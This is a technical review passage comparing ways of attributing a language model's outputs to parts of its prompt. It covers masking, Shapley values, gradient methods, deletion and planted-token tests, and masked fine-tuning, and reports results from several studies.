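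Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, train two networks that can explain a new prompt without querying the target model. They collect prompts and responses from the target model and train the first network, by comparing real pairs with mismatched ones, to give each pair an energy, a number that is low when the sentences belong together. The second network then learns to select prompt sentences so that the selected ones have low energy with a chosen response sentence and the rest have high energy. Training takes 20,000 queries to the target model.

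Rezaee and colleagues calculate that this starts to save queries after 20 prompts, because their version of LIME uses 1,000 queries per prompt. But their prompts average only about 15 sentences. At C-LIME's rate of ten runs per unit, each prompt would take 150 queries, and the savings would start after 133 prompts. Leave-one-out would take 16 queries per prompt, so the savings would start after 1,250 prompts.

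They evaluated the attributions by how well the model still produces the target sentence when it receives only the selected prompt sentences, minus how well it does so when it receives only the others. A larger difference is better. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote short biographies from lists of facts.

| Method | Gap, judged by whether the new text implies the target | Gap, judged by the target's log-likelihood |
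|---|---|---|
| Energy-based surrogate | 0.108 | 0.124 |
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.421 |
| Matching words in prompt and response | 0.060 | 0.725 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.180 |

The surrogate is clearly better than chance, and by the first measure it comes close to LIME without querying the model for each prompt. By the second, it is far behind LIME, and simple word matching beats both, partly because the task is largely to restate facts from the prompt.

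The surrogate also predicts which sentences are likely to matter from the wording of the prompt and the response, without measuring how the model's output changes when a sentence is removed from that prompt. Rezaee and colleagues describe their framework as observational, not causal. That may be good enough for routine monitoring of many similar prompts, but the surrogate is least reliable when a model has relied on something unusual, which is often the reason for running an attribution.

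### Selecting and merging phrases by hand

Researchers who want exact interactions often shorten the list of phrases so that they can run every state. They may mask only the informative words and treat the rest as background. Qin and colleagues, for example, mask the words of a multiple-choice question and its options, but not the template around them, such as "Answer:" and the option letters. MExGen likewise lets the user exclude punctuation, templates and system prompts.

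However, an exact table of interactions holds only for the template wording used to compute it. Qin and colleagues made small changes to the template, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers", and recomputed the interactions among the same question words. Even when the model's answer stayed the same, most of the strong interactions changed sign or changed in size by more than a factor of two. In one example, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, while the one among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

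The choice of phrases also depends on what the analyst expects to matter. The criminal-law researchers checked that their ten phrases mattered as a group, but not that the rest of the case was irrelevant. They could have tested this by keeping the ten phrases, masking the rest and checking whether the score stayed about the same. A first pass that takes little compute, such as running *ContextCite* over the whole prompt, could also suggest phrases that the analyst would have overlooked.

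The other way to save runs is to merge words into phrases. Qin and colleagues merge tokens into whole words, but they do this to compare models with different tokenizers. For example, Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into two tokens, while Qwen3-8B uses one.

Besides changing the Shapley values, merging hides how the individual words in a phrase affect the score. In the film example, merging "not" and "good" gives a phrase with an effect of 1.5, which doesn't show that "good" alone would lower the score by 2. Which words to merge depends on the question. Merging these two is right for finding out whether the model relied on the verdict "not good", but they have to stay separate to find out whether it used "not" to negate "good".

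## How masking compares with other attribution methods

Researchers with access to a model's internals can use attribution methods that take less computation than masking, sometimes only a single run of the model. To compare the accuracy of these methods with that of masking, researchers either make a model rely on a known phrase and check which methods identify it, or mask the phrases each method ranks highest and measure how much the output changes.

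### Four alternatives to masking

**Gradient times input** multiplies each number in a token's embedding by the gradient of the output score f with respect to that number, then adds up the products:

attribution of token i = ∇ᵢf(x) · xᵢ

Gradient-times-input uses a linear approximation to estimate the effect of replacing a token's embedding with a zero vector. One forward pass and one backward pass give the attributions of all tokens. A simpler variant uses only the length of the gradient vector, so its scores have no sign.

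**Integrated Gradients** averages the gradient at m points on a straight line from a baseline b to the real input:

attribution of token i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵢf(b + (k/m)(x − b)), for k = 1 to m

Integrated gradients needs a forward and a backward pass for each point on the path from a baseline to the input. Choosing the baseline means deciding what represents absence, which is also a problem for masking.

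**Attention weights** come from the model's attention heads, which copy information between token positions. Each head gives every earlier token a weight, and researchers average these weights over heads, usually in the last layer. This takes one forward pass. A weight measures how much of a token's vector a head copies, but not how that information affects the output.

**Relevance propagation** starts with the output score and divides it among the units in the layer below in proportion to their contributions, then repeats this layer by layer down to the input tokens. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that a modified form of gradient times input can compute AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation for models with attention. The computation then takes about one forward and one backward pass.

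The differences are easiest to see with invented scores that depend on two phrases. Each phrase's embedding is a single number, 1 in the prompt and 0 at the baseline.

| Output score | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ (needs both phrases) | 1 each | 0.5 each | 1 each | 0.5 each |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ (needs either phrase) | 0 each | 0.5 each | 0 each | 0.5 each |
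| 1 − (1 − x₁)² (levels off near x₁ = 1) | 0 for x₁ | 1 for x₁ | 1 for x₁ | 1 for x₁ |

In the first two rows, gradient times input equals leave-one-out, and Integrated Gradients equals the Shapley value. Gradient times input therefore also misses phrases that repeat each other. Both matches are exact for sums of products like these, but not for a language model. In the third row, gradient times input misses the phrase because the score is flat at the real input, even though masking the phrase would lower the score from 1 to 0.

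Huang and Chan (2026), in *Grad-ELLM*, timed several methods on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | What it needs from the model | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Attention weights | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input | Gradients | 0.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients at many points | 6.45 |
| Value Zeroing | One altered run per token | 45.20 |

Value Zeroing, which zeroes out one token at a time, is the closest of these to leave-one-out. It took about 70 times as long as gradient times input. Unlike masking, all four alternatives need access to the model's internals.

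### Planted answers

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, give an example of how much methods can disagree. On one film review, the same word, "eastwood", had the highest attribution by gradient length, the lowest by both LIME and gradient times input, and a middling one by Integrated Gradients. Nobody knew which was right, so they built models for which they did know the answer:

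1. Choose a rule, such as "the made-up token #0 means label 0, and #1 means label 1".
2. Copy some real texts, insert the tokens at random positions, and set the labels by the rule. Adding these copies makes the training set 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data alone.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain planted tokens. The first model should be right almost every time and the second only half the time.
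5. Calculate each method's precision, which is the share of its top k tokens that are planted, where k is the number of planted tokens.

The fourth step establishes which tokens the model relies on. The models trained on mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate on the planted texts, and the others were 50% accurate, so only the planted tokens could have predicted the label.

Bastings and colleagues used three rules: a single token, a token that counts only if another special token is present, and a pair of tokens whose order sets the label. They tested each on two sets of film reviews and one set of Wikipedia comments. The table shows precision averaged over the nine combinations of rule and dataset, for BERT and for an LSTM, an older recurrent network.

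| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| LIME, 3,000 masked samples | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients, best baseline | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Mean of the gradient's components | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Gradient length was nearly perfect on BERT but often found only one of the two planted tokens on the LSTM. Gradient times input did much better on the LSTM than on BERT. LIME, the only masking method in the test, was never the best, but it was the only one to score above 0.8 on both networks. That consistency is a good reason to use masking when you don't know which method suits a model.

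Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. Taking the length of the gradient instead of the mean of its components raised precision on BERT from 0.42 to 0.98. For Integrated Gradients on BERT, average precision was 0.65 with the mask token as baseline, 0.44 with a zero vector and 0.36 with the padding token. With the zero vector, Integrated Gradients had exactly the same precision as gradient times input in all nine tests. This may be because BERT rescales every token's vector to a standard size soon after the embedding layer, so shrinking the vector towards zero may change very little.

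The experiment also compared ways of removing words. Deleting them did worse on average than replacing them. LIME's average precision on BERT was 0.83 when the replacement was the unknown-word token and 0.78 when it was BERT's own mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the mask token did worse because it never appeared during the classifiers' training on the task, while the unknown-word token did. Kim and colleagues gave the same reason for avoiding the mask token.

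These results come from single training runs of models that are now several generations old. The rules were also unusually clear-cut, since a planted token completely determined the label.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used GPT-2, a decoder-only model, and a more natural cue. In the training data, one actor's name appeared only in positive film reviews and another's only in negative ones. When 0.3% of the training reviews contained these names, the model partly relied on them. Its accuracy on positive reviews was 84% with the original actor and 54% with the "negative" one. When 1% of the training reviews contained the names, the model misclassified every test review that contained the opposing actor.

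The researchers then inserted either the "negative" actor's name or a random name into 1,000 positive reviews. A good method should give the "negative" actor's name a larger attribution than the random one. Integrated Gradients separated the two least well. LIME was about as good as the researchers' own method, Head-based Token Attribution, at ranking the actor's name above random ones. Head-based Token Attribution left a wider gap between the two groups relative to their spread, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off. It also needs only one forward pass, compared with 3,000 for LIME.

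Raw attention weights don't show how a token affects the output. Head-based Token Attribution adds this information by multiplying, for each important attention head, the weight on a token by how far that token's vector would push the output towards one label. Eshuijs and colleagues developed the method after finding a few heads in GPT-2's later layers that attended to the actor's name and pushed the output towards a label. Switching those heads off reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 percentage points to 6, which is good evidence that they make up much of the mechanism.

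The comparison with LIME is less convincing, because the researchers designed their method around the way GPT-2 processes these names and then tested it on the same task. They also point out that a model may collect information about a whole sentence at its final full stop. Their method would then credit the full stop, while masking the original words would still show that the model needed them. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so this recent test doesn't show how the methods would rank on a current model.

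Grammar can also supply a known answer, because it determines which word should matter. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the plural "keys" requires "are". *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* provides a dataset of such cases. These cases are weaker evidence than a planted token, because a model could still have used another cue.

### Deletion tests

A deletion test needs no special training, so researchers can run it on any model. DeYoung and colleagues introduced two widely used versions in 2020. Let R be the k phrases an attribution method ranks highest, and let p(y | x_S) be the probability the model assigns to the original answer y when it receives only the phrases in S.

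comprehensiveness = p(y | x_N) − p(y | x_{N∖R})

sufficiency = p(y | x_N) − p(y | x_R)

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability after masking the top phrases, so a higher value is better. Sufficiency is the fall in probability after keeping only the top phrases, so a lower value is better, although the name suggests the opposite.

Both depend on k. A deletion curve avoids choosing one value by masking the phrases one after another, from the highest-ranked to the lowest. If pₖ is the probability after masking the top k phrases, the area under the curve is

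area = (1/n) Σₖ (pₖ₋₁ + pₖ)/2, for k = 1 to n

A smaller area is better.

The three-phrase film review shows how these tests can conflict. Converting its log-odds to probabilities gives 0.82 for the full prompt, 0.62 whenever "not" is kept and "good" is masked, 0.12 whenever "good" is kept and "not" is masked, and 0.50 when both are masked. Leave-one-out ranks the phrases "not", "good", "film", while the Shapley value ranks them "not", "film", "good".

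| Test | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, top two phrases | 0.32 | 0.70 | Higher |
| Sufficiency, top two phrases | 0.00 | 0.20 | Lower |
| Area under the deletion curve | 0.43 | 0.30 | Lower |

The Shapley ranking scores better on comprehensiveness because it masks "not" and "film" first, leaving only "good", which is strong evidence against the answer "negative". Leave-one-out scores better on sufficiency because "not good" gives the full probability even with "film" masked. Both rankings come from the same complete table of scores, so neither contains an estimation error. The results differ because the two tests measure importance differently.

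When k = 1, comprehensiveness is the drop in probability from masking only the phrase a method ranks highest. If leave-one-out uses the same score and the same stand-in for masked phrases as this test, it ranks phrases by that drop, so no other method can beat it.

Some methods train directly on deletion tests. Attributive Masking Learning, which Barkan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a network to mask as much of the input as possible without changing the prediction, while making the opposite mask change the prediction a lot. These goals are close to sufficiency and comprehensiveness. A method trained this way should do well on deletion tests, so showing that it is faithful requires a different kind of test.

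Evaluations also vary a lot in size. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* applies comprehensiveness, sufficiency and two other tests to six models, but with only seven prompts. Results from so few prompts are weak evidence of how methods would rank in general.

### Soft tests and the amount of text they keep

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency treat the top k phrases alike, even if one has ten times the attribution of another. In 2023, Zhao and Aletras proposed soft versions that use the sizes of the attributions. These versions require every attribution sᵢ to be between 0 and 1. The soft sufficiency test keeps each token with probability sᵢ, and the soft comprehensiveness test removes it with probability sᵢ. A removed token's embedding becomes a zero vector.

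Each test measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move from the original ones, using the Hellinger distance. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let Δ₀ be the distance when every embedding is zero. The scores are

Soft-NS = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ_keep) / Δ₀

Soft-NC = Δ_remove / Δ₀

Here Δ_keep and Δ_remove are the distances after keeping or removing tokens at random according to their attributions. Higher is better for both.

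Huang and Chan object that the amount of text these tests keep depends on a method's average attribution. In an extreme case, a method could give every token an attribution of 1. The sufficiency test would then keep the whole text, giving a perfect Soft-NS of 1, and the comprehensiveness test would remove the whole text, giving a high Soft-NC, also of 1. The method would get these scores without distinguishing any token from another.

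Less extreme differences in the number of words kept also matter in practice. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, Soft-NS kept an average of 80 words with random attributions, 62 with Grad-ELLM (Huang and Chan's own method), and about 20 with most gradient methods. Random attributions scored 0.132, higher than every method except Grad-ELLM, which scored 0.138. The gradient methods scored about 0.09.

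To fix this, Huang and Chan replace each sᵢ with sᵢ^α and choose the exponent α so that the average equals a fixed value π. For example, suppose one method gives three tokens attributions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. The first keeps 1.5 tokens on average and the second 1.07. Since the second set is the square of the first, the exponents make the two sets identical at any π. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

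This changed the ranking on film reviews. Attention weights rose from eighth of nine to third, and one gradient method fell from third to joint last. But Grad-ELLM stayed first and random attributions stayed second.

The table gives averages for Llama-3.1-8B, and higher values are better in every column. The soft tests use five datasets and the deletion test uses three. The deletion test measures how often the model's answer changes.

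| Method | Normalised Soft-NS | Normalised Soft-NC | Soft-NS, fixed attention | Soft-NC, fixed attention | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.401 | 1.115 | 0.566 | 0.500 | 0.269 |
| Random | 0.379 | 1.078 | 0.482 | 0.466 | 0.231 |
| Gradient times input | 0.329 | 0.974 | 0.582 | 0.523 | 0.265 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.331 | 0.872 | 0.571 | 0.511 | 0.245 |
| Attention weights | 0.278 | 0.430 | 0.569 | 0.516 | 0.276 |
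| Value Zeroing | 0.221 | 0.706 | 0.574 | 0.532 | 0.286 |

A faithfulness test should rank random attributions at or near the bottom. The deletion test does this, but the normalised soft tests rank them above every established method. On Mistral-7B, random attributions even had the best average score on normalised Soft-NC, ahead of Grad-ELLM. Huang and Chan suggest that Mistral's architecture may spread importance more evenly over the text. A simpler explanation is that the normalised test still doesn't measure faithfulness well. Their proposal makes the comparison fairer, but it hasn't produced a reliable ranking.

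The columns headed "fixed attention" come from another version of the test, in which Huang and Chan save the attention weights from the original run and reuse them after removing tokens, so the model can't redirect its attention. Random attributions then rank near the bottom, as they should. Grad-ELLM no longer leads, and Value Zeroing, which was last on normalised Soft-NS, has the best average on Soft-NC. This version ignores any effect a token has by changing where the model attends, so it measures only part of the model's reliance on that token.

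The ranking of methods also depends on the model. On normalised Soft-NS, attention weights had one of the lowest averages on Llama-3.1-8B but the highest on Llama-3.1-70B, where Grad-ELLM ranked fifth of eight.

Grad-ELLM also had an advantage in these comparisons. It combines gradients and attention over a chosen number of layers, and Huang and Chan say they chose the number that did best on the same soft tests for each dataset and model. They don't describe a similar search for the other methods.

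### Adding noise instead of masking

A method called Noiser changes a token's embedding slightly instead of replacing it. Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, designed it to keep inputs close to what the model normally receives. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random noise vector.
2. For each token, search for the largest amount of this noise that leaves the model's top prediction unchanged.
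3. Take the smallest of these amounts.
4. Add that much noise to each token separately. The token's attribution is the resulting fall in the probability of the original prediction.

The method uses ten noise vectors, and each search takes ten steps. If it repeats the search for every vector, it needs about 110 runs per token, compared with one for leave-one-out.

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues compared Noiser with nine other methods on six Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They used short factual prompts (Known), prompts where a word depends on an earlier one despite a distracting sentence (LongRA), and biography-style texts for the model to continue (WikiBio). Each method's score is the logarithm of the ratio between its combined soft score and that of random attributions, so zero means no better than random.

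| Method | Known | LongRA | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noiser | 1.81 | 5.07 | 5.58 |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| LIME | 0.44 | 0.48 | 1.54 |
| Last-layer attention | −0.04 | 0.47 | 0.26 |

Noiser scored highest for every model on every task. Occlusion, a form of leave-one-out, came second on two of the three average scores. But these are the original soft tests without normalisation, so they can favour methods with higher average attributions. This could explain part of Noiser's large lead, but finding out would require comparing the methods at equal average attributions.

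The LongRA results also contain a likely error. Eight of the nine competing methods have identical scores, to four decimal places, for the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models. Scores from two different models would be very unlikely to match this closely, so one column is probably a copy of the other. The Known and WikiBio results don't have this problem.

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues also gave the top half of each prompt's words to a separate 70-billion-parameter model and checked whether it could predict the answer. For "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", a capable model could predict "basketball" from the name alone. The test therefore measures whether the selected words are informative to another model, which doesn't show whether the original model used them.

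### Tracing influence through generated text

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, much of the attribution for the answer can go to that reasoning, as in Nguyen's translation example. If a researcher discards that attribution, the prompt sentences that influenced the reasoning get too little credit.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose CAGE, a method for passing credit for generated text back to the prompt. It can compute the individual attributions with masking, gradients or attention. It then sets negative attributions to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1.

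Suppose a model reads prompt sentences P1 and P2, then writes G1 and G2. G1 depends entirely on P1, while G2 depends 80% on G1 and 20% on P2. Dropping the attribution to G1 would leave P1 with nothing and P2 with 0.2. CAGE passes G1's share on to P1, giving P1 0.8 and P2 0.2. For longer texts, the same calculation follows every path through the generated sentences. If the matrix A contains the direct influences and I is the identity matrix, the total influences are

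Y = A(I − A)⁻¹

Setting negative values to zero keeps these calculations stable but discards evidence against an answer. In the film review, the Shapley value of "good" would become zero. Multiplying influences along a path is a simplification, because a sentence could affect G1 in a way that makes no difference to G2.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five underlying methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each method, they compared CAGE with the version that drops the attribution to generated text. Their deletion test replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens and measured the area under the curve in two ways. CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons on maths problems, with an average improvement of 16%. It also did better in all 40 comparisons covering questions that combine several facts and a task of listing facts from the prompt, with an average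 improvement of 11%.

Such a consistent result is good evidence that passing credit through generated text helps on these tests. The wins aren't independent, though, because they share models and prompts, and the two measures are closely related. Some of the wins are also tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185. Walker and Ewetz were testing their own method, CAGE, and they didn't compare it with surrogate models such as ContextCite, so the results don't show whether it would beat those models.

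Another test used maths problems with known relevant sentences, and inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the real ones. It measured attribution coverage, the share of real sentences that receive roughly equal parts of the attribution (between 0.5/G and 1.5/G each, where G is the number of real sentences). CAGE won 17 of 20 comparisons.

This measure has a serious weakness, because it can give a perfect score to an attribution that doesn't distinguish real sentences from distractors. With five real sentences and four distractors, equal attribution gives each sentence 0.11, within the accepted range of 0.10 to 0.30. Equal attribution also gets a perfect score whenever there are no more distractors than real sentences. The highest average in the test was only 0.635. CAGE's wins may partly reflect a more even spread of attribution rather than a better choice of sentences.

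### Where the two kinds of comparison disagree

No method was best for every model in either planted-answer or deletion tests, and details such as the baseline can matter as much as the method. Masking did fairly well in both kinds of test. LIME was the most consistent method in Bastings and colleagues' planted-answer test, and Value Zeroing had the highest average in Huang and Chan's deletion test on Llama-3.1-8B and the second highest on Mistral-7B. Raw attention weights are harder to judge because their ranking changed so much with the test and the model.

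The two kinds of comparison rank LIME and gradient times input in opposite orders. With planted tokens in BERT, LIME had a precision of 0.83 and gradient times input 0.44. In the Noiser comparison, gradient times input averaged higher than LIME on all three tasks. The models and prompts also differed, so it isn't clear how much of the reversal comes from the tests.

Walker and Ewetz allow a closer comparison because they ran both kinds of test on the same models, using maths problems. For Qwen 3 8B without CAGE, Integrated Gradients had an attribution coverage of 0.582 and masking only 0.230. Masking did slightly better in the deletion test, where lower is better, with 0.195 against 0.204. These results conflict partly because attribution coverage rewards methods that spread attribution evenly.

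Some disagreement would remain even with better measures. A planted-token test checks whether a method can find one strong cue the researcher already knows about. This helps someone looking for a shortcut in a classifier, but most answers from a language model depend on many phrases with weaker effects. Deletion tests cover those ordinary answers, but they measure what happens after masking, and in the film review, two exact attributions each score best on a different version of the test. Researchers could make a clearer comparison by planting an answer in a current language model and running both kinds of test on the same prompts, with random attributions as a check.

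## Whether masked inputs reveal normal behaviour

The main objection to masking is that a model's response to masked inputs may reveal little about how it handles ordinary text. If masking "not" in a film review lowers the score of the answer "negative", the model may have been relying on the word. But it may also be reacting to a padding token in the middle of a sentence, something it never saw in training. Researchers call such inputs out of distribution.

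To state the problem precisely, write the fall in score after masking a set of phrases S as a sum:

v(x_N) − v(x_{N∖S}) = C(S) + A(S)

C(S) is the effect of losing what the phrases contributed, and A(S) is the effect of the strange input. If the score falls by 3.5, C(S) could account for all of it, or C(S) could be 0.5 and A(S) 3, and one measurement can't distinguish these cases. Running more masked states doesn't by itself separate the two effects, because every state except the full prompt contains at least one stand-in. Even exact Shapley values and interactions therefore include A(S). Learned baselines are one attempt to make A(S) small.

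### When the attribution and the test share a mask

A deletion test can hide the problem if it masks tokens in the same way as the attribution method it is checking, because it repeats that method's measurement, including any error. In Kim and colleagues' example, a comma seemed important when a padding token replaced it, but not when the word "a" did. If a deletion test also replaced the comma with the padding token, the model's score would fall, and the test would count that as evidence for the attribution that ranked the comma highly.

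Comparisons between methods are also unfair when leave-one-out uses the same mask as the test. Leave-one-out scores already reflect how the model responds to that mask, but a plain gradient contains no information about it. If leave-one-out performs better on the test, it may have found the phrases the model relies on, or only the places where the mask disrupts the model's output most.

Using a different replacement in the test removes much of this advantage. But the two replacements may have similar faults, so getting the same result with a padding token and an unknown-word token is weaker evidence than getting the same result with a padding token and plausible words.

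### Image classifiers that react to the mask

Some of the clearest evidence that A(S) can be large comes from images. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a transformer that processes an image as a set of patches. For ResNet-50, they covered parts of 10,000 ImageNet photographs with black squares. For ViT-S, they dropped the patches without replacing them.

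As the researchers covered more of the image with black squares, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated labels, such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a grid of black squares looks a little like. The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers covered the least relevant regions first, and with a quarter of the image covered, most predictions had little to do with the original label. ViT-S usually kept its original prediction even with large parts of the image missing.

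Jain and colleagues then ran a deletion test with four explanations for each network: its own LIME explanation, one from an identical network trained with a different random seed, one from the other architecture, and a random one. ResNet-50's predictions changed at about the same rate with all four, so the test did not distinguish LIME explanations from random ones. The network's own explanation did best on ViT-S, and also on ResNet-50 after the researchers retrained it on images with half the patches removed.

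These results are historical and don't show how large the effect is in language models. Jain and colleagues treat text as the easy case because removing a word leaves no hole in the sentence. Deletion does avoid the strange token, but it can change what the text means. Deleting "not" from the film review reverses its meaning, whereas a photograph with missing patches still shows part of the same object.

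### Retraining on masked data

One response is to train a model on masked inputs so that they are no longer strange. Hooker and colleagues did this for image classifiers with a method called ROAR (remove and retrain), which they describe in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018):

1. Rank the features of every example by their attributions.
2. Remove the highest-ranked features, for example the top 10%.
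3. Train a new model on the altered data and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat with larger shares removed.

If the retrained model is less accurate, the removed features carried information that it could not get from the remaining ones. On artificial data, where the researchers knew which features were informative, accuracy stayed level until they began to remove those features, at the 75% mark. This is good evidence that retraining stops the mask itself from lowering accuracy.

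The procedure takes a lot of computation because Hooker and colleagues train five models for each attribution method and each share of the input removed. Comparing five methods at nine levels would take 225 training runs. Redundant words can also make the results misleading. If reviews contain both "awful" and "terrible", a new model can learn to use one when the other is gone, so accuracy may not drop even though the original model relied on the removed word.

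Madsen and others introduced Recursive ROAR in 2022 to account for redundant words. It removes features in stages, and after each stage it retrains the model and calculates new attributions for the remaining text. If a text contains both "awful" and "terrible", removing "awful" should give "terrible" the highest attribution, so the next stage removes it.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) point out in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that retraining can also leak the correct label. Suppose an attribution method tends to highlight the opening words of positive reviews and the closing words of negative ones. After those words are removed, the position of the gaps would reveal the label, and the retrained model could predict it accurately without using the remaining words.

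The most basic problem is that the retrained model isn't the one the researcher set out to explain. It has different weights and may rely on different words. ROAR can show that a set of features carries information about the label, but a deployed model may not use that information, or may use it differently.

A 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in the scores of ROAR and a related benchmark, ROAD. If the blurriness of an attribution map affects its score, a good score is weaker evidence that the attribution is faithful.

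Hase and colleagues (2021) also proposed training models on masked inputs. They called explanations based on unfamiliar inputs "socially misaligned" because users expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from its task. If the model never learned how to handle masked sentences, its response may instead reflect arbitrary tendencies it had before it was trained on the task.

### Masked fine-tuning

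Madsen, Reddy and Chandar also train on masked inputs, but they train the model that people will use. They worked with RoBERTa, which, like BERT, learned to predict masked tokens during its original training. That training typically masks only 12% or 15% of the tokens, whereas a deletion test may mask all of them. Fine-tuning on a task without masked tokens can also erase what the model learned about the mask token.

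Their method, masked fine-tuning, leaves half of each training batch unchanged. For each example in the other half, it picks a random masking rate between 0% and 100% and masks that share of the tokens. The model therefore learns its task both on full texts and on texts with any share of their tokens masked.

Masked fine-tuning, in which only some training examples are masked, did not reduce performance on unmasked text on average over 16 classification datasets. Masking every training example did reduce it, and training often failed to converge. The researchers also tested the models on inputs with every token masked, which leaves only the text's length. A model should then do about as well as always guessing the most common label. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse, so the masks were distorting their predictions. Models with masked fine-tuning matched this baseline.

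The researchers also needed to check partly masked texts, where nobody knows the correct performance. They used a statistical test called MaSF:

1. Record the model's internal values on validation texts masked at random.
2. Mask the test texts in the order given by an attribution method.
3. Calculate how unusual the internal values for these texts are compared with the recorded ones.
4. Combine the results into one p-value, and reject the claim that the masked texts are in distribution if it falls below 5%.

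The second step matters because attribution methods don't mask words at random. A model could be accustomed to random gaps but not to reviews with every adjective masked. Only the models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently. A pass is limited evidence, since the test can detect a difference but can't prove there is none. The test also rejected some fully masked datasets on which the model performed as expected, perhaps because the validation data contained few texts with every token masked.

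After these checks, Madsen and colleagues masked the highest-ranked tokens in steps, recalculated the attributions after each step, and compared the model's performance with its performance after random masking. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* reports a score, the area between the two performance curves in per cent, for film reviews (SST2) and for a set of synthetic questions (bAbI-2). A positive score means the method removed useful tokens faster than random masking did.

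| Method | SST2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search for the most damaging order | 56.4 | 41.1 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Gradient times input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Leave-one-out, size only | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, size only | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Gradient length | 12.2 | 28.5 |

The signed versions rank tokens that support the answer above tokens that oppose it, while the "size only" versions ignore direction. Madsen and colleagues conclude that masking-based methods are consistently the most faithful. The table supports this for signed attributions on film reviews. However, signed leave-one-out and signed Integrated Gradients are practically equal on bAbI-2, and the "size only" versions are close together on both datasets.

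Madsen and colleagues expected leave-one-out and beam search to do well, because leave-one-out also uses the same mask as the test and beam search optimises the test score directly. Masked fine-tuning makes it less likely that they score well because the mask token is unfamiliar to the model. They still have an advantage, because they measure the effect of masking, as the test does, while a gradient measures the effect of a very small change.

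The study doesn't measure how much masked fine-tuning improves the attributions. Measuring this would require running the same test on ordinary models, where Madsen and colleagues consider it invalid. They report higher scores than Recursive ROAR does. On SST2, for example, Integrated Gradients without signs scores 45.3 in their test and 32.9 in Recursive ROAR, on a relative scale. But the models differ, and Recursive ROAR can leak the label, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fine-tuning.

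Training took roughly twice as many epochs, or passes through the data. That is practical for a developer who already plans to fine-tune the model. The method is harder to apply to a finished decoder-only model, which usually has no mask token with a learned meaning. Madsen and colleagues suggest adding one through further training, or telling a chat model in the prompt that some content is redacted. Further training would change the model, so anyone auditing a system already in use would again be explaining a different model. A prompt doesn't change the weights, but an auditor would still need to test whether the model treats the gaps as missing information.

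Masking a word isn't neutral, even when a model has been successfully trained on inputs with random gaps. The model learns to make its best guess from the remaining words, so a word that the context makes obvious can score close to zero, as it can when words are replaced with plausible alternatives instead of masked.

### Building masking into the original training

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, an August 2026 report from the company Guide Labs with Madsen among its authors, makes training on masked inputs part of the definition of faithfulness. An attribution must satisfy two conditions for a stated set of interventions, such as masking single tokens:

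- **Agreement:** the attribution predicts the change in output that each intervention causes, with an error of at most ξ.
- **Validity:** training included the altered inputs that define the attribution.

The three-phrase film example shows why the set of interventions has to be stated. Leave-one-out gives "not" 3.5 and "good" 1.0, which are exactly the falls from masking each word alone. Their sum is 4.5, but masking both words lowers the score by only 1.5. The Shapley values, 2.0 and −0.5, add up to the correct fall for masking both words, but each is off by 1.5 for masking its word alone. Each attribution is therefore exact for some maskings and inaccurate for others, even when the mask is completely familiar to the model.

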